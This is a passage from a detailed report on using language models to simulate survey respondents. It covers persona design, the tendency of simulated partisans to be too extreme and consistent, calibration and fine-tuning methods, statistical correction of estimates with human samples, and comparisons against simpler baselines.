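To test the first two requirements, the team had GPT-3 and people list four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans. Human judges thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists came from a person. The judges guessed the writer's politics correctly for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent by chance.

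To test the fourth requirement, the team gave GPT-3 a person's answers to 11 survey questions and had it predict a twelfth. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly related). The simulated and human figures differed by only 0.026 on average. But each pair in the simulated data combined one simulated answer with one real one, so the test does not show whether two simulated answers go together as they should when a simulated household fills in a whole questionnaire.

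### Similar averages, wrong relationships

In 2023, another group of political scientists gave ChatGPT a harder test using the same election survey. They built personas from 7,530 respondents in 2016 and 2020, with details such as party, ideology and interest in politics, and generated 30 simulated answers for each person. The questions asked for a rating from 0 to 100 of how warmly the person felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the two main parties.

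ChatGPT's simulated averages were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, although that is a loose test when people's answers vary widely. The averages also put the groups in roughly the right order. But the simulated answers varied less than real people's, and simulated partisans were too extreme. Simulated Democrats rated liberals more favorably and conservatives less favorably than real Democrats did. Errors of this kind were 10 to 20 points.

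These errors matter even for the modest use that Horton and colleagues recommend, working out how many people a real experiment needs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other one has grown since 2012. For a 99 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the required sample is roughly

> (4.29 × standard deviation / size of the change)²

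In the human data, the preference had grown by 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the researcher needs about 300 people to detect the change. In ChatGPT's answers, the change was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, which gives about 30 people (33 by the team's more exact figure). With so few respondents, a real survey would detect the real change less than a third of the time.

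The team then used regression to estimate how each characteristic, such as age, race or ideology, related to warmth towards each group. Forty-eight percent of the estimates from simulated data differed significantly from the human ones. About a third of those, or roughly one in seven of all estimates, had the opposite sign and would have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. The estimates for ideology were the most accurate. The simulated data overstated the effect of party, and the estimates for many of the other characteristics were much worse.

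Personas with only political traits were about as accurate as those with both political and demographic traits. Leaving out political traits greatly increased the error for politically sensitive groups, such as the parties, Muslims, and gays and lesbians, but made little difference for most racial and religious groups. A party label is therefore worth including when the question divides the parties, but may add nothing otherwise.

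The results also changed over time. The researchers ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to those from April, but OpenAI updated the model before the July run. In July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were cooler, so personas tuned in April would have had to be tuned again.

### From party member to caricature

Including party labels in personas can exaggerate how much party members agree, because the model may give them all their party's typical view. *Random Silicon Sampling* used personas that included party and ideology as well as demographic traits. When GPT-3.5 simulated the 2020 election, 99.96 percent of Democrats voted for Joe Biden and 99.22 percent of Republicans voted for Donald Trump, higher shares than among the real respondents. Biden's overall share was still 57.4 percent, close to the 58.9 percent in the survey. This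 match is little evidence of the model's accuracy, because when nearly everyone votes for their own party, the total depends mainly on how many members of each party the researcher includes.

The same personas matched the survey on only one of ten policy and social questions, the one about income inequality. On several others, GPT-3.5 tended to give an inoffensive answer whatever the persona's politics. When asked whether families do better if the man works and the woman looks after the home, 96 percent of the personas said it makes no difference. In the survey, 57 percent of Black respondents supported same-sex marriage, compared with 96 percent of simulated Black respondents. Adding someone's party to the persona does not guarantee that the model will express that person's less fashionable opinions.

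Models newer than GPT-3.5 still tend to make people too consistent. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well a person's opinions on one issue predict their opinions on others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One of their measures was how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying dimension could explain.

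The simulated public was substantially more constrained than the real one. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the demographic traits in the personas, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so the models had been tying opinions too tightly to those traits. The main dimension was too dominant, and weaker patterns found among real people were missing. An economist might be looking for one of these weaker patterns, such as voters who want both higher pensions and lower immigration.

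Bang, Kim and Min (2026) show how large the distortion is when the persona also includes politics, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans. The table shows the results for a survey with 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 would match the human respondents.

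| Simulated value divided by human value | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different topics | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation in answers that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest and most capable model, did worst on every measure. The comparison is not quite fair, because it answered all the questions in one reply, so its earlier answers could influence its later ones, while the two open models answered each question separately. But the open models also simulated a public made up of people with consistently left- or right-wing views. Bang and colleagues contrast this with the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people form opinions issue by issue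 and that only the politically engaged are consistently left- or right-wing.

### Why randomness is a poor cure

Researchers can make the answers more varied by raising the model's temperature setting, which evens out the probabilities of the options, or by telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Both reduce the excessive correlations, as do longer life stories, but Bang and colleagues found that they do so mainly by making each persona's answers more random.

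Random answers weaken correlations in a predictable way. Reliability is the correlation between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. If two questions are equally reliable, then

> observed correlation = correlation between the underlying opinions × reliability

Suppose the underlying opinions of a set of personas have a correlation of 0.5. If their answers have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the answers is 0.4. If the reliability is only 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.2, which may match the real population. But the personas' underlying opinions are as ideological as before, and the correlation is lower only because they contradict themselves more often.

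Real people contradict themselves less often than the simulated personas do. When respondents to the survey in the table answered again ten days later, they switched to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases. Qwen's personas switched sides in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases, even with the usual remedies. A simulation that questioned the same households before and after a tax change would therefore show many changed opinions even if the tax had no effect.

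### Personas that depart from the party line

Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona lasting disagreements with its own party. The method has four steps.

1. **Drawing the hidden traits.** The program gives each persona a level of political engagement: high for 25 percent of them, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent. It also draws the importance of six values, such as tradition, security and achievement. Finally, it draws a random number for each topic, which determines whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than others who share its politics. Highly engaged personas never depart from the party line. Those with medium engagement do so on about half of the topics, and those with low engagement on about four in five. The prompt states all this in words, for example that on regulating banks the person is "noticeably more liberal than most people who share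 your general politics".
2. **Reading the answer.** The model gives a probability for each answer option.
3. **Sharpening.** The program raises each probability to a power of about 6.7 and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. A 60–40 split between two options becomes about 94–6, so the persona will nearly always give the same answer when asked again.
4. **Calibration.** The program shifts probability up or down the answer scale until the totals match those of a real survey, either for the whole public or within each party. The shift preserves the order of the personas, so one that was more favourable to a tax than another remains so.

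Methods should be compared at equal levels of persona consistency, because random answers can otherwise make the alternatives look better than they are. With reliability at 90 percent of the human level, the new personas had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three American surveys. For Qwen on the survey with 14 questions, the typical error per pair of questions works out at about 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the best alternative and 0.12 between two samples of real people. The new personas therefore remove about half of the best alternative's error in excess of the difference between human samples.

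Several further tests show where the gain comes from. Replacing the political traits with hobbies and daily routines made the correlations worse, so longer prompts alone do not explain it. Leaving out the disagreements with the party brought back much of the excess correlation. On Qwen, however, adding similar random departures directly to the probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt, worked nearly as well, so the language model itself contributed little to the gain. On Gemma, this hardly helped.

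With GPT-6.1 Sol, the new personas did better than the alternatives when the team matched only the whole public's totals, but worse than a simple instruction to vary the answers when the team matched each party's totals. The model applied each stated disagreement to every question on the topic, which made the answers within a topic too uniform. Its developer also does not expose the token probabilities that the sharpening step requires.

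The method also leaves simulated people too easy to persuade. In a real experiment, reading a news story about an issue such as crime or health care shifted people's views on related public spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's ordinary personas shifted by 0.64, and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48, which is still roughly four to five times the human effect.

A researcher must name each topic in advance, because disagreement on one topic does not carry over to others. Matching the party totals requires a real survey that asked the same questions. The disagreements are also drawn at random, so they can give Democrats a realistic amount of variety without showing which Democrats disagree. If older Democrats are warier of a new tax than younger ones, the random draw will not reproduce that difference. All the evidence comes from American political surveys, where party is the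 main division. The method may transfer poorly to countries with many parties or to questions about household spending.

### Personas built from measured values

Outside the United States, a party label is even less useful, and naming a country tends to produce stereotypes. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) build personas from the answers of real World Values Survey respondents. They use the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as how important God is to the respondent and whether abortion is justifiable. A language model turns each possible answer into a sentence that begins with "You", and a respondent's ten sentences make a persona. The average response across many personas estimates the country's answer to a new question.

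A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may infer that the person is conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues therefore had the model write the sentences in a way that guards against such inferences. Sentences without this precaution gave significantly larger errors, but whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them made no significant difference.

The averages improved, but the answers still varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature would spread them out, but it would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The team corrects for this by giving each option *k*, which has the value *r* on the answer scale and the original probability *p*, a new probability proportional to

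> *p*^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* × *r*)

*T* is the temperature, and larger values spread the answers more widely. The program then chooses *β* to restore the original average. In an invented example, a model gives four options, numbered 1 to 4, probabilities of 1, 4, 90 and 5 percent, for an average of 2.99. With *T* = 3 and no correction, the third option's share falls to 51 percent and the average to 2.79. With the correction, the third option has 53 percent and the average is 2.99 again. The team chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions, so the improvement in spread did not come simply from fitting the temperature to that question's answers.

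The test covered 35 other questions from the survey, 12 models and ten countries and territories, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan, Colombia and Britain. Most of these places have extreme positions on the map, which makes them hard cases. The value personas had smaller errors than country labels or demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. Errors fell most for places that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana, and this narrowed the gap between them and countries like Britain. Adding the person's nationality to the ten sentences made only a modest difference. Describing the answers in words worked much better than giving the model the raw questions and answers as examples.

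Information about national priorities, such as keeping order or giving people more say, reduced the errors for Japan and Sweden but increased them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Abels and colleagues caution that accurate predictions of national averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals, and that the models' training data may cover this set of values unusually well because scholars have written so much about it. They did not test any behaviour, such as saving or buying.

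### Predicting an attitude from a similar one

Some of this success is circular, because eight of the 35 test questions are closely related to items in the persona. Four concern religion: how important it is, how often the person attends services, whether they are religious and how much they trust religious institutions. The persona already includes the importance of God. Another test question is about divorce, and the persona includes views on abortion and homosexuality. The other three are about satisfaction with life, which is close to the persona's item on happiness, and joining boycotts and demonstrations, which are close to its item on signing petitions.

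Other test questions are less closely related to the values in the personas, such as whether incomes should be more equal, whether competition is harmful and how much people trust large companies. The value personas outperform country labels on a majority of the questions, so the closely related questions cannot explain the whole result. But an economist would want to see separate errors for the less related questions, which are more relevant to economic policy.

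Political labels raise the same problem. People call themselves libertarians partly because they object to interference with prices, so telling a model "You are a libertarian" nearly gives it the answer to the shovel question. The improvement that Qu and Wang got by adding facts such as donations to ecological groups may also reflect little more than an obvious clue. The personas of Bang and colleagues avoid the most direct form of circularity because they contain no individual's survey answers. However, describing a persona as more conservative than its party on climate still gives the model a strong hint about every climate question.

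Circularity does little harm if the aim is to fill in a missing answer. A pollster who knows how often people attend services can reasonably use that to estimate how much they trust the church. For this purpose, a language model adds something only if it predicts the missing answer better than a simple statistical model does from the same information. Abels and colleagues compared their personas with other prompts but not with a statistical model.

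The harm is greater when a policy could change the attitude in the persona. Suppose an economist simulates whether a tax rebate restores trust in the government, using personas that include the sentence "You do not trust the government". A model that follows its instructions will report continued distrust, whatever the size of the rebate. Party is safer to include because few people change it in response to one policy, but what it implies about a person's view of the economy can still reverse when a new president takes office. The persona should describe the person as of a stated date before the policy and leave out the attitude the experiment is meant to measure.

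## Fitting and correcting a simulation with human data

Researchers who have answers from real people can use them for more than writing personas. A few group averages are enough to choose a mixture of simulated people. Training a model takes thousands of past survey results, and correcting an estimate takes new answers to the question under study.

### Mixtures of simple agents

In a dictator game, one player chooses how to divide some money and the other has no say. Horton and colleagues simulated six dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In each game, the chooser picks between two divisions, called Left and Right. In one game, Left pays each player 400 and Right pays more in total, and 52 percent of the human choosers took Left.

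Without personas, the four models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek) chose quite differently from people, even though their training text almost certainly included the original results. The team then created three types of agent by telling each model to care only about the total payoff, only about fairness between players, or only about its own payoff. These agents followed their instructions with few exceptions.

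Six numbers describe each type, namely the share of its agents that chose Left in each game. For GPT-4o's efficient agents, which care about the total, these are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). For the human players, they are (0.52, 0.67, 0.27, 1, 0.78, 0.68). The team searched for the weights that bring

> *w*₁ × efficient + *w*₂ × fair + *w*₃ × selfish

as close as possible to the human numbers, measured by the sum of the squared differences over the six games. No weight may be negative, and the three must add up to 1. For GPT-4o, the best weights were 0.37 for efficient agents, 0.10 for fair ones and 0.53 for selfish ones. In a game where all the efficient agents choose Right and all the others choose Left, this mixture predicts that 63 percent of people will choose Left.

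The same human choices gave the fair type a weight of 0.10 with GPT-4o and zero with the other three models, so the weights do not measure how many people care about fairness.

A mixture with two free weights will usually fit six games better than a single type does, so it needs to be tested on new games. Horton and colleagues used two-stage games from the same study, in which the first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. For each model, they drew 100 agents using its fitted mixture weights. The squared error in the share choosing Left, averaged over the four models, was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models without personas. The typical error, taken as the square root, was about 31 percentage points instead of 43.

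That is a clear improvement, but the error is still large. On the six original games, guessing 50 percent every time would have given a squared error of only 0.074. That guess might do worse on the two-stage games because they are different, but it is a baseline worth including.

The mixture applies only to situations where the same motives matter. Horton and colleagues chose games where efficiency, fairness and self-interest could plausibly explain most choices. If people in a new setting also want to punish someone who treated them badly, no set of weights on these three types will represent that motive. A question about rent control would also need different types of agent. The weights describe the people who played the original games, and behaviour in such games varies between societies, so a researcher would need new weights for a different society.

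### Training a model on past surveys

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, together with the answers of 22 groups, such as people in the South and people who did not finish high school. They trained four base models to predict each group's full distribution of answers. If a share *p* of the group chose an option and the model gives it the probability *q*, the penalty is

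> the sum over all options of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

This measure is zero only if the two distributions match. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, so it discourages flattening.

The team tested the models on OpinionQA questions from surveys left out of training, and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the answers of the largest model, Llama 3 70B, and the groups' real answers. The last row compares the real respondents with random resamples of themselves, to show the smallest error one could hope for.

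| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no extra training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training on past surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resamples of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across the four models, training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 40 percent compared with the best prompt. (The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46 percent, which its table of distances does not support.)

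Training also made the errors more even across political groups. With an ordinary prompt, the smallest model's distance was 0.172 for Democrats and 0.196 for Republicans. Training reduced these distances to 0.099 and 0.105, cutting the gap between the parties by three quarters. The model improved about as much for age groups, which were not in the training data, as for the groups that were. Its answers also began to reflect the group named in the prompt. Before training, its answers for one level of education were no closer to that group's real answers than to those of other groups.

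More training data would improve the models, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring one of the smaller models down to a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the figure for resampled people.

Country differences are harder to learn. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, then tested them on other countries and on about 60 new questions. Training raised the average similarity for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 means identical distributions. After training, similarity was close to 0.89 for familiar questions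 in new countries, but only about 0.78 for new questions.

Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The trained model's similarity to the right country fell only to 0.786, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained. The model had probably learned mostly how people in any country tend to spread their answers across the options. They also found that the answers of all the models, trained or not, varied less from country to country than people's answers do. Training of this kind may replace a Western default with something closer to a world average, which would still simulate Kenya or Japan poorly.

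### When training helps one group and harms another

One shortcut is to train a model only on the groups it simulates worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with Bielik, a Polish model. They asked it to play members of 63 groups from China, Slovakia and the United States and to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. The five groups it matched worst were all American. They then trained it for less than 15 minutes on 1,180 examples of how these groups had answered questions on other subjects.

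The average distance for the five groups fell by 16.8 percent, but for the Chinese groups it rose by 50.2 percent. The training had raised the model's ratings for everyone, although the average rating is 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China. Slovaks benefited only because their average, 6.4, happens to be close to the American one. After the training, the five worst matches were all groups of older Chinese people.

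A test of all 58 untargeted groups together found no significant change, because the Slovak gains partly offset the Chinese losses. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to check each group separately, including untargeted ones. On a smaller Chinese model, the same method increased the error for four of the five Chinese groups it was supposed to help.

These findings all come from a single question and two models. Czolgowski and Iyasele also trained on each group's most common answer rather than its full distribution, so their examples contained no disagreement within a group. Suh and colleagues trained on full distributions for 22 groups, represented equally, and results improved for all of them.

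Fine-tuned models can also get wrong how answers to different questions are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared two ways of making a small Phi-3 model represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was an ordinary persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. On single questions from the World Values Survey, OpinionGPT was closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups.

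The study then computed the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups' average answers, and compared the simulated patterns with the human one. Two random halves of the human respondents gave almost identical patterns (a correlation of 0.999). The correlation with the human pattern was only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the persona prompts, so both methods failed to reproduce it. The persona prompts were not clearly better, because OpinionGPT's typical error was slightly smaller (0.64 against 0.68).

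A model trained on survey answers instead of Reddit posts might do better. If it matched every group on every question exactly, these links between group averages would also be right, but the links between opinions within a group would still be unknown.

### Correcting the estimate

Rectification corrects the final estimate without changing the model. A few hundred people answer the question, the model simulates each person's answer, and the researcher measures how far the simulated answers are from the real ones. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, which they call the difference estimator. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have called a general form of it prediction-powered inference.

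The derivation is short. Write each person's real answer as the simulated answer plus an error. Averaging over the whole population gives

> true average = average simulated answer + average error

A researcher can estimate the first term from a very large number of simulated people, because they cost little. The second term requires real answers, but only from a sample:

> corrected estimate = average of all simulated answers + (average real answer − average simulated answer, both for the people in the sample)

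Suppose a city wants to know what share of residents support a limit on rents. Of 10,000 simulated residents, 62 percent are in favour. The city also interviews 500 real residents and simulates the same 500 people. In the interviews 48 percent are in favour, compared with 60 percent in the simulation. The simulation overestimated support by 12 points for these residents, so the corrected estimate for the city is 62 − 12 = 50 percent.

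The same sum can also be written as 48 + (62 − 60), which starts from the real people's answers and adjusts for chance error in who was sampled. The simulated versions of the 500 were 2 points less favourable than the simulated city as a whole, so the sample probably contains slightly too many of the kinds of people who oppose rent limits.

The correction works even if the model is badly biased. If the model's answers had been another 20 points too high for everyone, both simulated averages would have risen by 20 points and the estimate would still be 50 percent. By contrast, the 10,000 simulated answers alone would have given 82 percent instead of 62.

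### Why the weight matters

Whether the correction is more precise than simply averaging the 500 real answers depends on how well the model predicts who says what. With *N* simulated people and *n* real ones, the variance of the corrected estimate (the square of its standard error) is

> variance of simulated answers / *N* + variance of (real − simulated answers) / *n*

Suppose real and simulated answers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*. The variance of their difference is then 2 × (1 − *r*). In the example, the correlation is 0.6, so this variance is 0.8 and the total variance is 1/10,000 + 0.8/500 = 0.0017. A plain survey of *n* people has a variance of 1/*n*, so it would need about 590 people to be as precise as the 500 interviews combined with the simulation.

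If the correlation is 0.3, the variance of the difference is 1.4, and the 500 interviews give only as much precision as about 345 would without the model. The researcher would have done better to ignore the model, because subtracting a simulated answer that is only weakly related to a person's real answer mostly adds noise.

The remedy is to give the simulated answers a weight λ between 0 and 1:

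> average real answer + λ × (average of all simulated answers − average simulated answer in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the model, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. If the two simulated averages represent the same population, they differ only by chance, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. Under the assumptions above, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is λ = *r* / (1 + *n*/*N*). The table shows the effective sample size of 500 interviews when the researcher also has 10,000 simulated answers.

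| Correlation | Worth at full weight | Best weight | Worth at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244 people | 0 | 500 people |
| 0.3 | 345 people | 0.29 | 547 people |
| 0.6 | 588 people | 0.57 | 761 people |
| 0.8 | 1,111 people | 0.76 | 1,280 people |

With a weight of 0.57, the estimate for the rent limit becomes 48 + 0.57 × 2, or about 49.1 percent. In practice, researchers estimate the best weight from the human sample. This works well with several hundred people but is less reliable with a few dozen.

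### How much simulated answers add in practice

A correlation of 0.6 would be unusually good. In the simulation of British inflation attitudes, the correlation between people and their simulated counterparts was about zero, so rectification would have gained nothing.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large American survey, with census data on more than 3 million people as the large pool. For the opinion questions, using the best language model was equivalent to adding 2.8 percent more respondents on average, or about 100 people on top of the survey's 3,544. For the health questions, the gain was 2.6 percent.

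Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys did better, with average gains of 7.5 percent for opinions and 12.2 percent for health. The gains from all methods varied widely by question and were largest where a person's circumstances mostly determine the answer. The gain for home ownership, among the largest for any opinion-survey item, was over 20 percent. Gains were usually smaller for estimates of a relationship, such as the effect of education on an opinion after allowing for age and sex, than for estimates of an average.

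Language models have an advantage over statistical models on new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model needed roughly 1,000 respondents' answers to do as well.

Sometimes the researcher has only a model's stated percentages for the whole population, with no simulated counterpart for each respondent. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* shows how to combine those percentages with a human sample. If the model's past estimates have been about as accurate as interviewing 25 people, its estimate counts as 25 people, no matter how many simulated answers it is based on. In the rent example, that gives (500 × 48 + 25 × 62) / 525, or 48.7 percent. The weight doesn't have to be exact, since on average any weight up to twice the right one improves on the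 human sample alone.

On polls from October and November 2026, which no model could have seen in training, each of the 16 models in the study provided as much information as polling between 7 and 49 people. Averaging several models adds little because they make the same mistakes. On weekly American poll questions, the best model was equivalent to polling 31 people, and combining it with twelve others raised this only to 33.

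Real answers to other questions helped more. When the prompt included the results of three other questions from the same poll, the best model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 38 people. Including half of the poll's results raised this to about 50. The effect was greatest for subgroups. The model's estimate for a demographic or political group was as accurate as a sample of 27 members of that group, and this rose to 163 when the prompt gave the whole public's answer to the same question. A pollster with a reliable national figure but few interviews in each group can therefore get much more accurate group estimates from a model by including that figure in the prompt.

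### Dividing a budget of human answers

Researchers cannot use the same person's answer for both fine-tuning and rectification, because a model's error is smaller on people whose answers it was trained on than on everyone else. They therefore have to divide a limited number of interviews between the two uses.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared the options on three questions: how many calories people had eaten in a day, whether their standard of living was better than their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of their decisions. They used four small models, with personas or fine-tuning. Without correction, each method's average error over the three questions was between 35 and 86 percent of the true value. After correction with data from 100 people and a tuned weight, it fell to between 2.8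 and 5.4 percent.

Most of that improvement came from the human answers. The tuned weights on the simulated answers averaged 0.15 for the calorie question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the 100 human answers. With these weights, the human and simulated answers together were as informative as 101 to 114 human answers alone. With the simulated answers at full weight, that range fell to between 27 and 86, so an untuned correction can be worse than using only the human answers.

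For the calorie question, Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 20 percent went to fine-tuning and 80 percent to correction. When a larger share went to fine-tuning, the simulated answers improved precision more, but the error also increased. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, and caution that the exact percentages will depend on the survey.

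Given this result, fine-tuning may not be worthwhile for a single estimate. When 60 percent or more of the answers were used for fine-tuning, the simulation added only about 1.2 percent to the precision of the answers left for correction. If 800 of 1,000 answers are used for fine-tuning, the remaining 200 are worth about 202, while averaging all 1,000 would use the full information in each. Using new interviews for fine-tuning makes more sense if the researcher plans to ask the model many further questions. Training on existing survey data, if available, uses up none of the new interviews.

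Questions also differ in how much correction they need. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes predicting this from earlier surveys that both people and a model answered, so that a researcher can plan a new survey without a pilot. To minimise the total variance across questions when every answer costs the same, the number of people per question should be proportional to the square root of that question's remaining variance. A question with four times the remaining variance of another would then get twice as many people.

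### What the human sample must provide

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give economists two conditions for valid results. When researchers test how well a model predicts something, the test data must not overlap with the model's training data. When they use a model's output to estimate a quantity, they must check some of that output against measurements they trust. Ludwig and colleagues apply the second condition to simulated survey respondents and conclude that these can amplify a small human sample but not fully replace it. In their examples from finance and politics, which used models to classify texts, changing the model or the prompt changed the size, significance and even the sign of the estimated effects. Researchers can't tell which of these estimates is right without a sample to check them against.

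The first condition matters for simulated surveys too. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other collections of older questions, probably because it had memorised some of the survey's published results. A researcher who estimated a model's worth from such questions would give it far too much weight on a new question. Interviews carried out after the model's release avoid the problem.

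Rectification also requires the human sample and the simulated pool to represent the same population, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains. Suppose the 10,000 simulated residents include too many graduates, which raises their average from 62 percent to 66. The plain correction would still subtract 12 points and give 54 percent instead of 50. It removes the response error but leaves the 4-point composition error, so the researcher still has to get the mix of personas right.

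An unrepresentative human sample is harder to detect. The correction assumes that the model's average error is the same among participants as in the population. Suppose the model overstates support for the rent limit by 12 points among residents who answer surveys and by 20 points among those who do not. If the two groups are the same size, the model's average error is 16 points and true support is 46 percent, but the corrected estimate is still 50 percent. Simulating more residents would not reveal the mistake. Survey weights can help if the researcher knows how participants differ from the population and applies the weights to the correction as well. Wei and Zhu do this, but warn that the method does not by itself correct bias from people who refuse to answer or whom the survey never reaches.

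A single correction for everyone can also make some groups' estimates worse. If a model's estimates are 20 points too high for men and 4 points too high for women, subtracting the average of 12 leaves the estimates 8 points too high for men and 8 points too low for women. In the calorie survey, the overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Correcting each group separately avoids this problem but requires interviewing enough real people in every group, while simulations were supposed to reduce the number of interviews.

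Rectification changes the estimate but not the simulated people. That is enough for a poll, but in a simulated economy, errors spread from household to household before anyone corrects the total. Researchers therefore have to use the human data to improve the households before the simulation starts, either by adjusting the mix of agents or by training the model.

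## Checking a simulated population before relying on it

Researchers should set aside some of their human answers at the start, because if they use them all to build or correct a simulation, they will have none left to test it with. They should also write down in advance which checks the simulation has to pass and how large an error they will accept. Otherwise, they can keep changing the prompt or the model until the results look right. Jamie Cummins warns about this "analytic flexibility" in a 2025 paper included in Recht's reading list on silicon samples.

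The acceptable error depends on the decision. Suppose a city will limit rents if most residents are in favour. An error of 7 points doesn't matter if simulated support is 80 percent, but it could reverse the decision if simulated support is 54 percent.

### Comparing the simulation with simpler methods

A simulation is only worth running if it works better than simpler ways of getting the same numbers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three open models each respondent's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, along with the population's distribution of answers. They then had the models predict that person's answers to 14 other questions.

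| Method | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographic traits | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 52.1% |
| Random forest on traits and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

The random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, learned from about 960 other respondents each time, while the language models had no training on the survey. Ku and colleagues stress that Qwen still reached about 90 percent of the forest's accuracy. Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 80 percent of it. Qwen closed a little less than half of the gap between that baseline and the forest, and Gemma closed less than a tenth.

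Similarities between the questions also made the test easier. Each of the 14 questions closely resembled at least one of the 28, so a model could, for example, predict someone's trust in political parties from their trust in other institutions. A researcher simulating answers on a new subject, with no survey results to put in the prompt, should expect a figure lower than 52 percent.

Another baseline is to ask the same model directly how the public would answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, compared this method with simulating individuals, using the Cooperative Election Study, a large American poll. Asking directly was consistently more accurate and cost much less. Its accuracy also varied more predictably across groups and questions, so a pollster could better judge in advance when to trust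 it.

Baselines also make an error easier to interpret. In one of its tests, Verasight had GPT-5.2 play 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other mostly non-political subjects. The average error was 14.5 points per answer option. That is large, because the questions had 305 options in total, so the average option had only 17 percent of the answers. The errors add up to about 85 points per question. Each misplaced answer counts twice in that total, once for the option that lost it and once for the option that gained it, so about 43 percent of the simulated answers were misplaced. By comparison, giving every option an equal share misplaced only 36 percent in the test by Meister and colleagues, which used different questions.

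### Checking each group separately

Verasight sells human surveys, so it has an interest in showing that simulated ones fail, but it describes its June 2026 test, code-named THESEUS, as an attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The company started with census records for 1,000 adults, which gave their age, sex, race, education, income and location. It then used statistical models trained on about 15,000 of its own interviews to add each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 gave the probability that each persona would choose each answer to 16 questions, and Verasight weighted the results to match the population.

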